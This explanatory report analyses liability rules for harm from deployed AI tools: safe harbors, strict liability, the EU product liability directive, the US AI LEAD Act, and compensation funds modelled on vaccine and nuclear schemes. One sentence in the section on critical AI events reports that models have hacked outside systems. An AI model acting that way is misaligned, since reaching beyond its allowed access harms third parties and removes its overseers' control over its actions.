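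Whether customers should welcome a safe harbor depends mostly on what the deployer would do without one. In the example of the 1,000 requests, severe courts lead the deployer to do exhaustive review, and customers suffer 6 of harm and recover 0.6. With a safe harbor for standard review, they suffer 10 and recover nothing, so they are worse off by 4.6 while the deployer gains 6.6. But if the safe harbor persuades a deployer to lift a ban, customers gain 40 even without compensation, because the tool prevents 50 of harm from human errors and causes 10 of its own.

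Legislators can also pay victims from a source other than lawsuits. Ball cites estimates that about half of the money from US injury lawsuits reaches the victims, compared with 85% under the federal program that compensates people injured by vaccines.

No rule that protects careful organizations fixes the flaw Shavell found in negligence law. With a safe harbor, the deployer would still profit from using the tool on the simple requests, where using it does more harm than good even with review.

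## Rules that charge for harm however much care was taken

A safe harbor builds on negligence, so a deployer that qualifies pays nothing for the harm that remains after review. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. On the 1,000 simple requests, where even reviewed use does more harm than good, a deployer under negligence gains $7,000 and uses the tool. Under strict liability it would lose $3,000, so it leaves the work to its staff, which is better overall. A strictly liable company therefore has to consider how much to use AI as well as how carefully.

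Under strict liability, courts also don't have to decide how much care was enough. In the earlier example with three levels of review, a strictly liable deployer bears the total cost to everyone, so it chooses standard review whether the local judges are severe or lenient about care. But it gains only 2 from that choice, compared with 12 under a clear duty to review.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, collects other arguments scholars have made for strict liability for AI. One is that fairness requires a party to pay for the results when it exposes others to far more risk than they expose it to. Another is that strict liability makes outcomes easier to predict and reduces litigation. Several of the scholars he cites would hold developers in particular liable, because a deployer can do less to prevent harm as a system becomes more autonomous. They are unsure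 how much this would slow the adoption of safer technology.

Product liability is the strict rule that AI companies are most likely to face, but courts still have to use judgment in applying it. The injured person has to show a defect, so a court would have to decide whether a chatbot that is wrong once in 200 answers is defective or just imperfect. Companies may find that decision as hard to predict as a ruling on whether they took reasonable care.

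### Errors that never happen

The main objection to strict liability is that the deployer pays for every error the AI makes but gets no credit for the human errors the AI prevents. With the original 1,000 requests, careful use is worth 52 to everyone combined but only 2 to the deployer. If the deployer expects to pay double, it bans the tool.

Lyons and others reply that the law should treat human and AI errors alike. This could mean charging the deployer for both, or excusing the AI's errors as long as it does less harm than the staff it replaces. The two versions have opposite effects. The table shows the deployer's gain compared with a ban, in thousands of dollars.

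| What the deployer expects to pay for | Unreviewed use | Reviewed use | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the AI's harm, nothing for staff errors | −40 | −8 | Ban |
| Double the AI's harm, a fifth of the harm from staff errors | −30 | 2 | Reviewed use |
| All the harm from both | 40 | 52 | Reviewed use |
| Only AI harm beyond what staff would have caused | 20 | 12 | Unreviewed use |

In the last row, staff would have caused 50 of harm and the unreviewed tool causes 30, so the deployer owes nothing and has no reason to spend 8 on review. People often propose the same test for self-driving cars, which would pass if they crashed less than human drivers. The test is reasonable for deciding whether to allow a technology, but it is a poor test of care because the tool could do much better than the staff at a small cost. A court that wants careful use should compare the harm the tool caused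 with the harm it would have caused after review.

Charging companies for both AI and human errors works, but the law does this only in part. An employer is vicariously liable for its employees' careless mistakes but usually owes nothing for reasonable ones. Legislators are unlikely to make companies pay for every reasonable mistake, but they may not need to. In this example, a deployer that expects to pay double for the AI's errors will still prefer reviewed use to a ban once it pays for more than 16% of the harm from human errors. If it already pays that much under ordinary negligence law, strict liability for AI won't lead it to ban the AI.

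The reply fails when the tool does work that nobody at the organization did before. Suppose a charity considers offering a chatbot that explains eviction notices to tenants who can't afford a lawyer. The chatbot would prevent mistakes that tenants now make on their own, for which nobody owes them damages. Under strict liability, the charity would pay for the chatbot's errors but save nothing by preventing the tenants' mistakes, even if the law treated human and AI errors equally. The charity would have to be rewarded for the benefit in some other way, such as through a grant.

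### Europe makes software a product

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive settles this by covering AI systems and other software, whether the customer installs it, finds it inside a device or uses it over the internet. It applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

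*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian developer's guide to the change, notes that a faulty update or a missing security update can make the manufacturer liable for as long as it controls the software. The older idea was that a manufacturer's responsibility is fixed on the day the product leaves the factory.

Injured people still have to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but the directive makes this easier. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), courts must be able to order companies to present their evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling it specially. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. The company can then try to disprove them. In most countries it can also escape liability by showing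 that scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to reveal the defect.

An injured person can sue the developer, the maker of a defective component or, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer. Whether a deployer counts as a manufacturer depends on what it does with the system. In Januschewsky's view, a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT doesn't become a manufacturer, though she remains liable for mistakes in her letters under the existing rules. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and supplies the result to customers may also count as one.

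The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work at all. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so Moffatt could not have used it to recover the fare difference, and neither could a job applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejected. It does cover the kind of injury suffered by the shopper hurt by the falling shelf, but it doesn't treat information as a product. The hardware chain could therefore argue that its chatbot worked as software and only supplied bad information. Courts will have to decide when a wrong answer counts as a defect, and for generative AI this may matter more than anything else in the directive.

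The directive takes effect through national laws, which many countries hadn't finished. Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished by late summer (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, and five with no known progress, including Spain and Greece. Januschewsky reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and that it was in the official gazette by the 27th. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). In countries that miss the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

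The effect on most deployers will therefore be indirect. Developers have more reason to make their systems safe, and an injured person can also sue the developer without proving carelessness. Deployers remain liable for their own careless use. This is an advantage over pure developer liability, under which deployers stopped checking in De Chiara and colleagues' model. But people who suffer financial loss or discrimination must still prove the deployer's fault, without the help that the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have given them.

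Some lawmakers want that help back. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that centrist parties that usually vote together disagree about such a proposal.

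### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court when one harms them. Durbin had previewed the bill at a hearing where three parents testified that chatbots had harmed their children, and the sponsors present it mainly as consumer protection, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.

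PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill's four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and selling a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous. Only the last is strict liability. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that it would apply even to a developer that had taken "all possible care". The bill's definition of harm is much broader than the European directive's and includes financial loss, damage to reputation and mental distress.

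Under the bill, a deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It could also be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or out of reach. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* adds that a deployer could ask the court to drop it from the case if the developer is available and able to pay. Because a company that bought its chatbot from a financially weak startup could take on the startup's liability, the bill would push deployers toward large or well-insured vendors.

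Economists have more often recommended the reverse. De Chiara and colleagues describe work by Hay and Spier (2005) on products whose users injure other people. If users can pay for the harm and can see how safe the product is, making them solely liable gives the best result. If they can't pay in full, it may help to make the manufacturer cover the shortfall. For AI, that would mean developers covering damages that small deployers can't pay, which would give developers a reason to be choosy about their customers.

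The bill would also make any contract term between a developer and a deployer unenforceable if it unreasonably limits liability under the act or under state law on AI harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. In Mack's figures, 88% of AI contracts cap liability, so courts would have to decide which of those caps are unreasonable.

In August 2026 the bill had four sponsors and had not come to a vote, according to PolicyRisk. Hawley has since announced another bill, which would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. A recklessness rule would have little effect on the 1,000 requests, because a deployer that merely skips review of routine answers probably isn't reckless. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm urged strict liability for developers, while several Republicans worried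 about falling behind China (Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). A House Democrat, Lori Trahan, has proposed a bill to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

### Does heavier liability hold back useful technology?

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers' product liability costs with their research spending. Research spending rose with liability except at very high levels of liability, where it fell. At the average level of liability in the sample, research spending was about 15% higher relative to sales than it would otherwise have been. The link was stronger for research on products than for research on production methods, which fits the idea that companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits.

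The data come from manufacturers in the early 1980s, and the comparison can't rule out other differences between industries with many lawsuits and those with few. Still, it suggests that the direction of liability's effect depends on how much companies have to pay. A developer fixes its errors when they cost it a little, but may leave the market if it expects enormous costs.

Lawsuits over medical implants led some suppliers to leave the market. In the 1980s a small company, Vitek, sold jaw implants containing Teflon, made by the chemical company DuPont. Many of the implants broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied only a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases but spent millions of dollars on them. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants also alarmed suppliers, and in the early 1990s DuPont and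 other large suppliers stopped or restricted sales of materials for permanent implants.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after suppliers of implant materials faced lawsuits over the implants. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. Patents for the materials showed no significant change, since implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business, so the damage fell on the implant makers downstream. In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which lets most suppliers of implant materials get out of such lawsuits early unless they broke the purchaser's specifications or also made or sold the implant.

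The suppliers left because a market worth very little to them could produce thousands of claims, which were expensive even when the suppliers won in court. Large AI developers are less likely to leave, because business customers are their main market and they can raise prices. DuPont's position is more like that of a company that gives a model away and earns nothing from its users, or a startup that earns $24,000 a year from a hardware chain and could face a $350,000 claim over one shelf.

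Liability on users has had a different effect. In an earlier paper, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after states limited doctors' malpractice liability, especially in the specialties that attract the most claims. Doctors who fear lawsuits want safer equipment, and inventors supply it. Deployers that are liable for wrong answers could likewise create a market for better models and for tools that check them. But the doctors in the study went on treating patients, whereas a deployer that responds to liability by banning AI would have no reason to buy those models or tools.

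*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells an AI model to several competing companies. The developer may invest too little in safety because its customers keep part of the benefit. Minimum safety rules raise the investment, but strict ones cut profits and may slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. Shifting liability for accidents from the customers to the developer changes little, because the two sides bargain over the price of access. De Chiara and colleagues reach a different result because customers in their model, unlike those in Tsoy's, don't know how much the developer has invested.

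### Paying for vaccine injuries without a lawsuit

A government can also replace lawsuits with compensation for injured people. In the early 1980s, American parents sued the makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, claiming that it had caused brain damage in their children. By the end of 1984, only one company was still selling it nationwide, and health officials advised doctors to postpone some booster doses. The price rose from well under a dollar a dose to more than $11 in 1986, most of it to cover liability.

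The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 set up a fund. Anyone who believes a covered vaccine injured them has to apply to it before suing the manufacturer. A table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours. If an injury matches the table, the claimant doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it or that anyone was at fault. Claimants whose injuries don't match must prove causation. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease it protects against, and the fund has paid out more than $5 billion.

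Vaccine supply recovered. Amy Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, found that clinical trials of new vaccines rose about 2.5-fold for diseases affected by three policies that made vaccines more profitable. Only one of the three was the 1986 act, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of removing lawsuits.

The fund itself gives manufacturers almost no reason to be careful, because the tax is the same for a company with many injuries as for one with few. Even so, a whooping cough component with fewer side effects replaced the old one in the 1990s. Regulators approve each vaccine and can withdraw it, and the 1986 act required doctors to report certain reactions. Most AI tools have no such regulator, so a fund that copied only the payments would remove the lawsuits without adding another check on safety.

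A fund is attractive for AI because injured people can claim from it without accusing anyone. The Florida emergency doctors reacted to being accused, whether or not anyone paid. A radiologist or compliance officer who fears being named in a lawsuit might be much less inclined to avoid an AI tool if injured people applied to a fund instead.

### How reactor owners insure each other

In the 1950s, US companies were unwilling to build nuclear reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which kept them liable for accidents but limited the amount. Today the owner of a reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country contributes up to about $160 million per reactor, which makes around $16 billion available. If that isn't enough, Congress decides what to do. The same insurance pays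 no matter who caused the accident, and in the most serious accidents the companies give up the defense that they were careful.

The act made the first commercial reactors possible, but orders still dried up in the 1970s as costs rose. Its effect on care is harder to isolate, because a strict regulator oversees the same plants. Trout argues that the insurance helped make operators more careful. One insurance pool covers all the reactors' liability to outsiders, so it can inspect plants and give advice without losing customers to a more lenient rival. A separate insurer, owned by the utilities, requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the company's top two executives lost their jobs.

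Owners who might have to pay for each other's accidents have a reason to care about each other's safety. But the shared fund for losses beyond the private insurance has never had to pay, so the industry's fear of losing public trust and facing tougher regulation probably mattered more than the risk of paying for another owner's accident.

Trout wants a similar scheme for the most advanced AI, with strict liability on the developer alone, a cap and compulsory insurance. He thinks a cap far above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. The scheme would cover only events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. A careless deployer would owe nothing for those events, so deployers would have one less reason to take care. That matters less if, as his sources expect, deployers can do little to control highly autonomous systems.

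### What would count as an AI injury?

A scheme that pays regardless of fault needs another way to decide who gets paid, and its definition of a qualifying event can exclude accidents it was meant to cover. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the worst at a US commercial reactor, insurers paid about $71 million. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that it wasn't an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the category in which companies give up their legal defenses, so that rule didn't apply. Trout suggests defining critical AI events by the money lost, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat or what the event affected, such as power or water systems. The near misses he includes would be the hardest to define. AI companies have disclosed several cases in which their models hacked outside systems, and experts could argue for years over which of those cases could easily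 have become a catastrophe.

Ordinary errors by deployers need something closer to the vaccine injury table. This is feasible where the tool leaves a record and both sides accept the same standard for what counts as correct. For example, a fund could pay any customer who lost money because a chatbot's answer contradicted the company's published policy. It would have resolved Moffatt's claim in minutes. This approach would work much less well for a hiring tool, because nobody can say which rejected applicant would have got the job.

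Medical tools fall in between. Suppose a fund pays $100,000 to each patient whose scan an AI system wrongly marked as clear. If 1% of cleared scans contain an abnormality the system missed, the rate given to some of Bernstein's mock jurors, the fund needs $1,000 for every cleared scan. The vaccine program's 75-cent charge is enough because the program compensates roughly one person per million doses. A radiologist working alone would also have missed many of the abnormalities, and many would do no harm, so the fund would have to investigate each case, which the table was supposed to make unnecessary.

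How deployers behave depends on how the fund raises its money. If every deployer pays the same amount, reviewing saves it nothing, so nobody reviews and the fund runs out of money. If the fund charges each deployer for the payments its own errors cause, the deployer has the same incentives as under strict liability, without the litigation, but it still gets no credit for the human errors that the tool prevents.
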